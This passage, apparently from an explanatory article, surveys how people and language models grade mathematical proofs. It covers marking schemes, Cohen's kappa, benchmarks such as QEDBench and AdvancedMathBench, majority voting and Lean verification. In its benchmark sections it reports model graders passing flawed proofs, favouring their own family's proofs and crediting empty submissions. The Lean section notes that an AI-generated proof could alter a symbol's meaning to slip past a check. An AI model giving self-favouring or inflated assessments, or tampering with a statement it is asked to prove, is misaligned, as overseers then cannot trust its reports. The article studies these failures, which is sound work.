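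A more serious error is to assume a steady state and derive λ < μ, which proves only the "only if" half of "if and only if". The other half needs a separate argument, and the grader can't supply it as a repair without writing part of the proof for the model.

### Valid routes that the scheme leaves out

Little's law gives a shorter derivation of the average wait. It states that the average number of customers present equals the arrival rate times the average time each spends there. If *W* is the average wait before service, that number is λ(*W* + 1/μ). A new customer has to wait for the clerk to serve everyone already present, so *W* equals that number times 1/μ. Solving for *W* gives λ/(μ(μ − λ)), without calculating the probability of any queue length.

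A grader who followed the table literally would give this solution at most 5 points out of 10. The scheme should therefore give full marks to any complete and valid solution, and explain how to credit partial progress by other methods. For one olympiad problem, Chen awarded partial credit according to the strength of the bound a student had proved, whereas a model's draft scheme awarded it for steps in the official solution.

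Even when they have only a general scheme, model graders can wrongly mark students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes did this.

### Marking blind and marking twice

Knowing who wrote a proof can change how people judge it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante asked nine mathematicians to evaluate six arguments. Most accepted an argument when they believed a colleague had written it, but were more critical of the same argument when they believed it came from an undergraduate. An evaluator should therefore remove the models' names and, if possible, mix in students' answers in the same typeface. Experts may still recognise a model by its style.

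Marking by question instead of by script also helps. Exam boards typically split scripts up so that one examiner marks many students' answers to the same question, according to the English government's guidance *What happens after you have taken your exams or assessments* (2026). A chemistry exam described in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used one teaching assistant per question. The assistant and the instructor marked about the first 20 answers together and kept a log of alternative solutions and unusual cases to keep later marking consistent.

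Having one assistant mark every student's answer makes the marks consistent, but if that assistant misunderstands something, every student's mark suffers. A second grader can catch this. In the thermodynamics exam studied in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024), two assistants marked every problem, and a third regraded students whose results would have forced them to repeat the semester. The second grader should work without seeing the first one's marks. Checking an existing mark is quicker, but it is easy to accept a plausible mark without enough scrutiny.

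Averaging is a poor way to settle a disagreement between two graders. If one gives a proof 7 out of 7 and the other gives it 2 because of a fatal error, the average of 4.5 is wrong whichever grader is right, so they need to look at the error together. They should also keep their original marks, because the agreed marks don't record how often they disagreed.

Human marks deserve the same scrutiny as a model's. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a review of 19 disputed marks on handwritten university exams changed the human mark in 11 cases and the model's in 7. The review covered only disagreements, so it couldn't catch mistakes that the human and the model both made.

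### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two experts each pass or fail the same 100 proofs:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 60 | 10 |
| A fails | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80% of the proofs, but some of that is luck. Each passes 70%, so if they had marked at random at those rates, they would both pass 49% and both fail 9%, for 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

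κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two experts grade 100 proofs. Both pass 80, and each fails 10 that the other passes. They agree on 80% of the proofs, but chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is −0.11. This can easily happen with a strong model because it writes few bad proofs.

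Researchers often measure agreement between marks on a scale with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Others report the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap in points between two sets of marks and is easier to interpret.

### How closely human graders agree

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reports on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the national exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.84 in mathematics, 0.69 in science and 0.65 in English, although the English figure is based on only eight questions.

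The best model in each subject agreed with the examiners (0.86, 0.74 and 0.75) slightly more than the examiners agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the models were more accurate, because a grader whose marks vary less at random can agree better with two inconsistent humans than they do with each other, even if it shares their misconceptions. All three authors work for Medly AI, the company that ran the mock exams.

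University proofs are harder to mark consistently. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), four professors scored seven student proofs out of 10, and their scores differed by 3 points or more on at least four of the proofs. The study was small and used elementary theorems, but it shows how much experienced markers can disagree about the seriousness of an error.

A shared marking scheme probably helps graders agree. In the proof-based course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same level of solution quality for 86.7% of the answers. When they disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed an error.

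*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) has much larger samples from two university computer-science exams, with two graders marking each student's work. The two graders' totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35 on the first exam (570 students) and 5.13 out of about 65 on the second (1,038 students), or 7% to 8% of the available marks. On the first exam, the average gap ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points depending on the pair of graders. The students submitted code, so the gap may be different for proofs.

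### ProofBench and ProofGrader

Ma and colleagues used expert marks to find out what a model grader needs. They collected 145 problems from six mathematics competitions held between 2022 and 2025, and had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write a proof for each. They called the resulting set of 435 proofs ProofBench. (Vals AI's benchmark of the same name is unrelated.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro used the reference solutions to draft a marking scheme for each problem. In an earlier trial, two experts had rated sample schemes from 0 to 3, and in the last round both gave 35 of the 36 schemes a 2 or higher. They judged about 85% of the schemes in the final set to be reasonable and of high quality.

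Five experts with competition experience practised together to agree on edge cases, then scored the proofs from 0 to 7. They could credit valid approaches that the scheme didn't mention. In total, 41% of the proofs were marked by more than one expert. Scores for the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and the experts settled disagreements by discussion.

The researchers next asked six models to grade the proofs, with and without the reference solution and the marking scheme. For four of them, the mean absolute difference from the experts' scores was:

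| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution. Only o3 graded best when given both, and some of the smaller differences could be chance. Without either, o3 scored bad proofs too high, by an average of 1.7 points for those that the experts had scored from 0 to 2.

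Part of this improvement comes from using the same marking scheme as the experts, which shows the grader the steps they reward, rather than from finding more errors. When the researchers gave o3 a different scheme, even a fresh draft by the same model, its scores moved further from the experts'.

The final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median score. Its mean absolute difference from the experts' scores was 0.93, compared with an average of 0.98 for single runs. It came within one point of the experts' score 77.7% of the time, but the experts still agreed better with each other.

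A points scale was especially useful for choosing between proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and ProofGrader chose one per problem. The experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have earned. The choices of a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, because it couldn't rank proofs with the same label.

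ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps and, in other proofs, deducted points twice for a single flaw. Among the single-run graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average but did not overrate o3's, which is a good reason not to have a model mark its own exam. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

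### How the wording of a marking policy changes the marks

Several groups tested models on grading students' university exams in 2026 and found that small changes in the instructions could have large effects. Habibullah and colleagues first told each model to be a strict but fair teaching assistant. They then tried a harsher version, in which they told the models to give the minimum defensible score and included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

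On the exam worth 35 points, 14 of 17 open models then differed from the human average by at least 8 points, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. Commercial models were less affected. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. The new sentence contradicted the marking scheme, which allowed partial credit, but the experiment did not establish that this conflict caused all the failures.

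On the second exam, the same wording brought seven of the 17 models closer to the human marks, because those models had been too generous. An instruction to be strict can therefore make a grader more accurate on one exam and much less accurate on another. Fine-tuning five small models on about 3,900 marked answers from both exams made them much less sensitive to the harsh instructions, which then changed their error by at most 0.32 points.

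In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models mark a discrete mathematics exam taken by 28 students. A policy that gave more credit for valid but imperfectly presented ideas brought every model's marks closer to the human ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00. But the correlation between its totals and the human ones fell from 0.58 to 0.34, so it became worse at telling strong students from weak ones. The lower error is unsurprising, because the researchers added the generous policy after seeing that the first policy was too harsh on this exam.

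Stating exactly what earns each point looks more promising than asking the grader to be strict or generous. One question in the quantum mechanics exam from *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* asked students to draw and explain a diagram of Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method. The original scheme gave 1 point for a correct diagram and 2 for a detailed mathematical description. GPT-5.5 gave one student 2 points for a plausible sketch of the wrong kind of diagram. The researchers then split the 3 points among five specific items, such as the labels on the axes and the angle of rotation, and the student's mark fell to 0.5, the same as the official mark. Across all 40 students, the mean absolute difference from the official marks on this question fell from 1.1 points to 0.4.

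More detailed marking instructions don't always improve AI grading. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested 27 sets of instructions on psychology assignments from three British universities. Gemini 3 Flash did worse with a university's full marking criteria than with none, and telling the models not to bunch their marks in the middle improved none of them. The full criteria probably didn't help because essay criteria describe general levels of quality, while a good scheme for a derivation lists things a grader can find on the page.

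Unwritten course conventions are another source of disagreement. In the study by Mahinpei and colleagues, o3-mini often found real mistakes but deducted more marks for them than the assistants did, and it also deducted marks for leaving out steps that the course allowed students to skip. On the last of five linked parts, the two groups of assistants agreed on 93% of the answers, but the model agreed with each group on only 33%. An examiner can reduce this disagreement by writing down which steps students may skip and how to treat errors from earlier parts.

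Even with a detailed scheme, a model may be reliable only on the easier answers. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, had GPT-5 mark a large first-year exam and used a filter to pass doubtful cases to people. GPT-5 matched human accuracy only when the filter was set to leave about 70% of the items to people. Some of the difficulty may have come from reading handwriting, which isn't an issue with an AI tutor's typed answers.

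An examiner who revises a marking policy after comparing a model's marks with human ones should test the final version on answers not used in that comparison. Corsi and colleagues chose their instructions using 20% of the assignments and measured agreement on the other 80%. The researchers who rewrote the Grover scheme did not test it on different answers. They wrote it after studying disagreements on the same 40 scripts, so it may help less with a new class.

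## Language models as graders of proofs

For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking about 1,360 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. Grading with a language model takes far less expert time, but language models often pass flawed university-level proofs and fail valid ones. An evaluator who uses one needs to know how often it makes each kind of error.

### What a model grader receives and returns

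A model grader receives a single message containing the problem, the proof and instructions. The evaluator can add a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. The grader returns a score or a pass/fail verdict, usually with a list of the errors it found.

Researchers test a grader on proofs that experts have already marked and count its false acceptances and false rejections. These counts depend on the lowest mark the researchers treat as correct. On the 0–7 olympiad scale, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) counts only a 7 as correct, while *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) also counts a 6. If an expert gave a proof 6 because of a small gap, a grader that passes it makes a false acceptance in the first study and a correct decision in the second.

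The wording of the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Naik and colleagues gave six models three sets of instructions for marking olympiad proofs without a reference solution. The strictest set required them to check every step, and most models then rejected nearly all the flawed proofs but also many valid ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and flawed proofs, fell by 27.3%. Averaged over all three sets, the best and worst models differed by only 11 points.

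### QEDBench: seven graders against 48 experts

QEDBench has 272 problems in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a proof for each. The experts scored every proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. Where possible, two experts marked each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. A pass is 0.9 or more, which allows one small oversight but no logical error.

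Seven models then marked the same proofs. The experts had passed 67.7% of them. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best grader overall, passed 74.1%, including 38.0% of the flawed ones, so it wrongly accepted about 12 of every 100 proofs it marked.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because the flawed proofs it passed offset the valid proofs it failed. It passed 39.6% of flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of valid ones. GPT-5.2 Pro's figures imply that it failed about 9% of valid proofs and misgraded about 18% of all proofs, compared with 21% for DeepSeek-V3.

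The graders' bias varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts, who let writers skip standard steps. *QEDBENCH* concludes that models are too lenient on discrete mathematics and too harsh on analysis.

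Much of this pattern could appear even if a grader were equally good at every subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem in differential equations but only 27.3% in combinatorics, so the graders had far more flawed proofs to wrongly accept in combinatorics. Suppose a grader always accepts 40% of flawed proofs and rejects 10% of valid ones. If 95% of the proofs are valid, it will accept 87.5% of all proofs, which is 7.5 points too few, but if only 40% are valid, it will accept 60%, which is 20 points too many. The complex analysis result is also based on very few problems.

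Each problem had two marking schemes. The expert scheme allows standard graduate-level theorems, while the course scheme penalises advanced theorems that the writer uses without deriving them. Under the course scheme, the graders had these error rates:

| Grader | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
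| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

Under the stricter course scheme, GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptances fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, but its false rejections rose from about 9% to 11.0%, and its share of correct verdicts stayed at about 82%. *QEDBENCH* takes this as a sign that a model's own marking habits affect its grades more than its instructions do. The experiment is weak evidence for that because the experts marked only under the expert scheme, so a grader that followed the course scheme perfectly would have disagreed with them whenever a proof relied on a forbidden theorem.

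The researchers also checked whether models favour their own family's proofs. After adjusting for the experts' scores and each grader's general strictness, they found effects between −0.014 and +0.033 on the 0–1 scale. Ma and colleagues found a much larger bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which overrated its own olympiad proofs by the equivalent of 0.20.

Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX code (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Correlations this small account for only about 3% of the variation in scores, so LaTeX density explains little of Llama's leniency.

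Some of the partial marks are hard to defend. When a model ran out of time, its submission contained only the problem and an error message. The experts gave these submissions zero, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case for "including the correct problem context and formatting". These marks are too low to count as passes, but they inflate the average score.

### AdvancedMathBench: finding the right error

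*AdvancedMathBench* also checks whether a grader finds the actual mistake. One part is a proof-writing exam with 200 undergraduate problems and 45 doctoral problems. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5% at undergraduate level and 48.9% at doctoral level. A specially trained model graded its proofs. The other part tests graders on 888 proofs written by models.

Reviewers with PhD-level training marked these 888 proofs and labelled each error as fatal or recoverable. For example, one proof was meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve must be a circle if one exists, but not that one exists, so the reviewers called this error fatal. They called an earlier mistake about the direction of a vector recoverable.

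The models marked the proofs without a reference solution. In the table, the last column shows how well a model's reasons matched the reviewers' when it correctly rejected a proof. A full match earns 1 and a right verdict with poor reasons earns 0.5. (The column divides one published score by another, so it is approximate.)

| Grader | Valid proofs failed | Flawed proofs passed | Quality of reasons |
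|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 21.1% | 26.7% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 0.92 |

GPT-5.5's 0.75 means that up to half of its correct rejections could have had poor reasons. Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer flawed proofs, but it usually pointed to the right error in those it rejected. Wrong reasons matter more for a tutor that marks a student's work than for an exam score, because the student may rewrite a correct step.

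These error rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary exam. The researchers kept proofs that another model had marked inconsistently and removed those that were easy to mark. They also counted a proof as correct only if the reviewers had recorded no errors, even recoverable ones. In 11 of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 passed, the missed error was a reference to the wrong earlier step, which few examiners would fail a student for.

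Models that are good at writing proofs are not always good at grading them. On the 31 doctoral-level problems used in both the proving and grading parts, GPT-5.5 proved 62%, the most of 11 model configurations, but ranked eighth as a grader. GLM-5.2 proved only 36% but ranked first. The rank correlation between proving and overall grading was 0.21, which could easily be chance with so few configurations. Proving correlated much more strongly with rejecting flawed proofs (0.78), but better provers also tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), so part of that correlation may reflect strictness.

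### Why graders get proofs wrong

Many models are much better at recognising valid work than at finding errors. *QEDBENCH* cites experiments by Jain and colleagues in which model graders accepted more than 96% of correct answers but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. The researchers call this agreeableness bias. Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b show a milder form of it in AdvancedMathBench, but GPT-5.5 doesn't.

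A polished proof can hide a missing assumption. One QEDBench problem concerns the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, and the result holds only if the graph is connected. The experts gave 0.5 to proofs that omitted this assumption. A Claude model gave one of those proofs 0.9 and praised its structure.

Omissions are hard to catch because no line is false. If a proof establishes only one direction of an "if and only if" statement, every calculation may be correct, and a grader has to compare the whole argument with the question to notice the gap. In AdvancedMathBench, 51 of GPT-5.5's 112 false acceptances involved a conclusion without enough justification, and another 14 involved a missing case or an unfinished argument.

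Naik and colleagues describe two other ways graders miss errors. A grader may repeat the flawed reasoning in its own analysis and approve it, or it may fill a gap with its own argument without noting that the proof lacked one. They used the second tendency by telling the grader to repair the proof, then fail the original if the repair was more than trivial.

In some QEDBench runs, the language models grading proofs could write an analysis before or after giving a score. They often described a substantial error and still passed the proof.

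False rejections, by contrast, usually come from excessive strictness. In AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about routine steps or harmless notation. The similarly strict model grader that Mahinpei and colleagues tested agreed with the graduate assistants on the quality of only 67% of answers, while the assistants agreed with each other on 87%.

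Some rejections counted as false are correct, because the human markers missed an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reviewed 50 olympiad proofs that human markers had passed but Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini had failed. The model had found a critical error in 27 of them. Another 15 had minor errors, and the other 8 objections were nonsense. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The researchers did this review themselves, and the result favours their method, but it suggests that published false rejection rates for strong graders are too high.

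### Marking each proof several times

An evaluator can have each proof graded several times and accept it if most of the grades are passes (majority vote) or only if all of them are (unanimity).

Suppose one check passes a share *a* of flawed proofs and fails a share *r* of valid ones. If *n* checks make their errors independently, unanimity passes *a*^*n* of the flawed proofs and fails 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* of the valid ones. The table uses *a* = 40% and *r* = 5%:

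| Rule | Valid proofs failed | Flawed proofs passed, independent errors | Flawed proofs passed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 35% | 34% |
| All three | 14% | 6% | 30% |
| All eight | 34% | 0.1% | 30% |

A majority vote helps little here because 40% is close to even odds. If a single check passed 60% of flawed proofs, a majority vote of three independent checks would pass 65%.

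In the last column, the grader always misses the flaw in 30% of the flawed proofs and passes each of the others one time in seven. A single check still passes 40% of flawed proofs. Extra checks cannot bring that rate below 30%, and each one still fails additional valid proofs.

Language models that grade proofs tend to pass the same flawed ones. Grayzel had three inexpensive models mark 1,000 olympiad proofs using reference solutions. The published figures imply that the models passed about 10%, 18% and 28% of the flawed proofs. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed only 0.5% of the flawed proofs, but all three passed about 7%.

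Repeated checks by the same model can make the same mistakes even more often. The trained grader in AdvancedMathBench passes a proof only if all eight of its checks pass it. A single check fails 18.6% of valid proofs, so eight independent checks would together fail 81%. The grader actually failed 20.6%, so the eight checks nearly always agreed on valid proofs.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as it found an error. This takes at most seven checks, and fewer for proofs with obvious errors.

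The table shows what unanimity, or rejecting a proof after any objection, changed in the three experiments. Some of the rates follow from other published figures:

| Experiment | Change | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayzel, three models | Majority to unanimity | 16% → 7% | 9% → 22% |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | One check to as many as seven | 34% → 18% | 8% → 15% |
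| *AdvancedMathBench*, trained grader | One check to eight | 23% → 15% | 19% → 21% |

Whether a majority vote or unanimity works better depends on how many of the proofs are valid. At Grayzel's error rates, if 90 of 100 proofs are valid, a majority vote gives about 10 wrong verdicts and unanimity about 21. If only 30 are valid, a majority vote gives about 14 and unanimity about 11. Unanimity therefore suits a weak model's proofs, or cases where passing a flawed proof would do real harm, but it is a poor choice for counting a strong model's errors.

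Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote barely changed the results, however many checks they added. Naik and colleagues had more success running 12 checks with eight different sets of instructions and passing a proof if at least eight checks passed it. On one of their three test sets, this raised the balanced accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. The model also gave the same verdict three times in a row on 92.0% of proofs, up from 76.8%. Different instructions probably help because they make the checks less likely to miss the same error.

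### Reference solutions, training and smaller steps

A grader with a reference solution doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in the reference solutions to make 48 new solutions, which experts marked from 0 to 7. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement.

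Two experts agreed at 0.76. The best models stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. The average gain from this material was only 0.06, and some smaller models did worse with it because they couldn't follow the reference solution. The planted errors may also be unusually hard to spot, since the rest of each solution closely follows a correct one.

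A majority vote over 16 attempts improved agreement by only about 5% in relative terms. The researchers set the models to answer with little randomness, so the 16 attempts were probably similar.

In the paper's own method, MABGrader, the model writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the defences are, rating the promising ones more often. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 0.46 with a majority vote using ProofGrader's instructions to 0.63 with MABGrader, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66. These figures are rough because they come from only 48 solutions.

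Reference solutions may help cheap models most. Naik and colleagues tested models without them and found that the small ones were up to about 10 points less accurate than the leading ones. Grayzel provided reference solutions and found no such gap for the best small models. The open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts' pass/fail decisions on 87.5% of 200 proofs, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 71.5% for failing every proof. Marking cost $0.32 with gpt-oss-120b and $32.45 with Opus, at May 2026 prices, though Opus was slightly better at ranking the proofs by quality.

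Training on expert marks can bring larger gains, but it needs far more marked proofs than one course can supply. *AdvancedMathBench* started with a 35-billion-parameter model that passed 48.4% of flawed proofs and failed 23.9% of valid ones. It trained the model on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs, rewarding it for finding the right error as well as for giving the right verdict. Most of these proofs were flawed, so at one stage the model failed 43.2% of valid proofs. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs fixed this.

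With eight checks, the final grader passed 15.0% of flawed proofs and failed 20.6% of valid ones. GPT-5.5 passed 20.0% of the same flawed proofs and failed 36.8% of the valid ones. But the comparison used only 94 proofs. The final grader was also trained on other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so it may do less well on a new exam.

Another option is to split a proof into smaller steps, as *FaithSieve* (2026) does, and give the grader evidence from formal checks of those steps. On university textbook proofs, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict 87.0% of the time when it marked the proof directly and 92.5% with this method. The share of fully correct results, including the location of any first error, rose from 75.0% to 84.5%. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote the proofs, so their errors may be easier to find than those of current models.

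### Newer models as graders

Developers have since replaced the leading models tested in QEDBench and AdvancedMathBench. Studies of newer graders have mostly compared one model with another or used small samples of expert marks.

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 398 theorems from recent computer science papers. GPT-5.5 marked each proof three times, and the majority verdict counted. Opus 4.8 then marked the same proofs. The ranking of the eight models and settings stayed the same, and the number of theorems with an accepted proof changed by at most six. But the choice of grader can decide a close comparison. The paper also compared four ways of organising the search for a proof, and switching the grader cut the count from 96 to 84 for one method and raised it from 93 to 96 for another, which reversed their order.

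One of the researchers read 10 of the accepted proofs and found all of them correct. A sample of 10 is too small to rule out that as many as a quarter of the accepted proofs are wrong.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared language models' marks with human marks on 90 proofs. Single marks from Nemotron, NVIDIA's open model, had a correlation of 0.56 with the human marks. Averaging five marks per proof raised the correlation to 0.73, and combining Nemotron with Gemini raised it above 0.8. Averaging worked because Nemotron's marks varied a lot from one attempt to the next. It can't correct an error that Nemotron makes every time, but adding a second model can help with such errors.

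The same work found that Gemini 2.5 gave proofs 0.34 points more than Gemini 3.1 on the 0–7 scale, and that human marks were closer to Gemini 3.1's. An evaluator who changes graders halfway through a comparison could mistake this gap for a difference between the models that wrote the proofs.

The newest models can grade very harshly. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's marks for 56 student projects averaged 48.1 points out of 100 below the teaching assistants' marks, and Opus 5.5's averaged 41.2 points below. Yet Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74, so a grader can rank work fairly well and still give marks that are far too low. Haiku 4.5's marks averaged only 6.3 points below the assistants', but their correlation was 0.46. These gaps may not carry over to proofs, because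 the projects were in data science and the models used a slightly different marking scheme.

An evaluator therefore needs some expert-marked proofs of the same kind as the exam's before choosing a grader. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) used 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, none of them from the test itself, to develop its grader's instructions. A set that size is enough to reveal a grader as lenient as Llama 4 Maverick, but it can't separate two good graders, because a false acceptance rate of 10% measured on 50 flawed proofs has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

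## Proofs checked by computer

Even good model graders pass some flawed proofs. Lean avoids this by requiring the writer, human or model, to spell out the proof as code, so that a program can check every step. The main risk is then a mistranslation, so somebody has to check that the code matches the exam question.

### A small theorem in Lean

The average wait at the help desk is λ/(μ(μ − λ)), which should be positive whenever customers arrive more slowly than the clerk can serve them. In Lean, with *a* for the arrival rate and *s* for the service rate, the theorem and its proof could look like this:

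```
theorem wait_positive (a s : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (h : a < s) :
    0 < a / (s * (s - a)) := by
  have hs : 0 < s := by linarith
  have hd : 0 < s - a := by linarith
  exact div_pos ha (mul_pos hs hd)
```

The top two lines are the formal statement. They introduce two real numbers, assume that *a* is positive and less than *s*, and give the conclusion. In the proof that follows, the lines that begin with `have` show that *s* and *s* − *a* are positive, using `linarith`, a command that derives simple inequalities from those already established. The last line applies two theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, to show that products and quotients of positive numbers are positive.

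If somebody changes *s* − *a* to *a* − *s* in the fourth line, `linarith` finds no proof and Lean rejects the file. If somebody deletes the assumption *a* < *s*, Lean rejects any proof, because the theorem is then false. For example, the formula gives −1.5 when *a* = 3 and *s* = 2.

Commands like `linarith` only construct a proof. According to the Lean manual, a small program called the kernel then checks it, so a bug in a command can't cause Lean to accept a false step.

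### What acceptance guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems that the file uses. Acceptance doesn't show that the statement means what the examiner intended.

Confirming that a proof is complete also takes some care. Lean lets a writer put the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that a theorem can appear proved in the editor while relying on an earlier result that contains a `sorry`. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem shows whether it depends on a `sorry`.

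The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, since a file could, for example, change the meaning of a symbol in the statement. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. The examiner writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submission proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and only permitted axioms. It can also check the proof with several independently written kernels. A flawed formal proof is very unlikely to pass these checks.

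A rejection is harder to interpret, because the code can fail even when the mathematics is right. In one algebraic geometry problem, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct strategy, but Lean couldn't automatically find a technical fact that the code relied on. The answer therefore got no points, though a human examiner would probably have given it most of them.

### From 33.5% to 100%

That example comes from *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in early 2026 on 200 problems from qualifying exams and textbooks. Of these, 82 were in real and functional analysis, 34 in probability and 15 in algebraic geometry. For each problem, the model received the question in English and a Lean statement that experts had written and reviewed, so the test didn't measure whether the model could translate the question into Lean. The model then had up to 40 turns to search Mathlib,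 run code and submit a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%.

Several of the researchers work at Vals AI, whose ProofBench has the same turn limit and similar tools. On October 29, 2026, four systems were tied at 100% on ProofBench: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised prover from Logical Intelligence. Sonnet 5.5 averaged under six minutes and $0.56 per problem. In the March paper, Opus 4.5 averaged over an hour and $1.34.

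Vals AI revised the benchmark between these two scores and warns against comparing versions, but the revision probably explains little of the rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, scores only 26% on the new version, not far above its predecessor's 18.5% on the old one. If the new problems were much easier, it should have scored far higher.

A score of 100% also means that every formal statement in the benchmark can be proved, although some could still be easier than the English questions they formalize.

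### Conditions matter even with an exact checker

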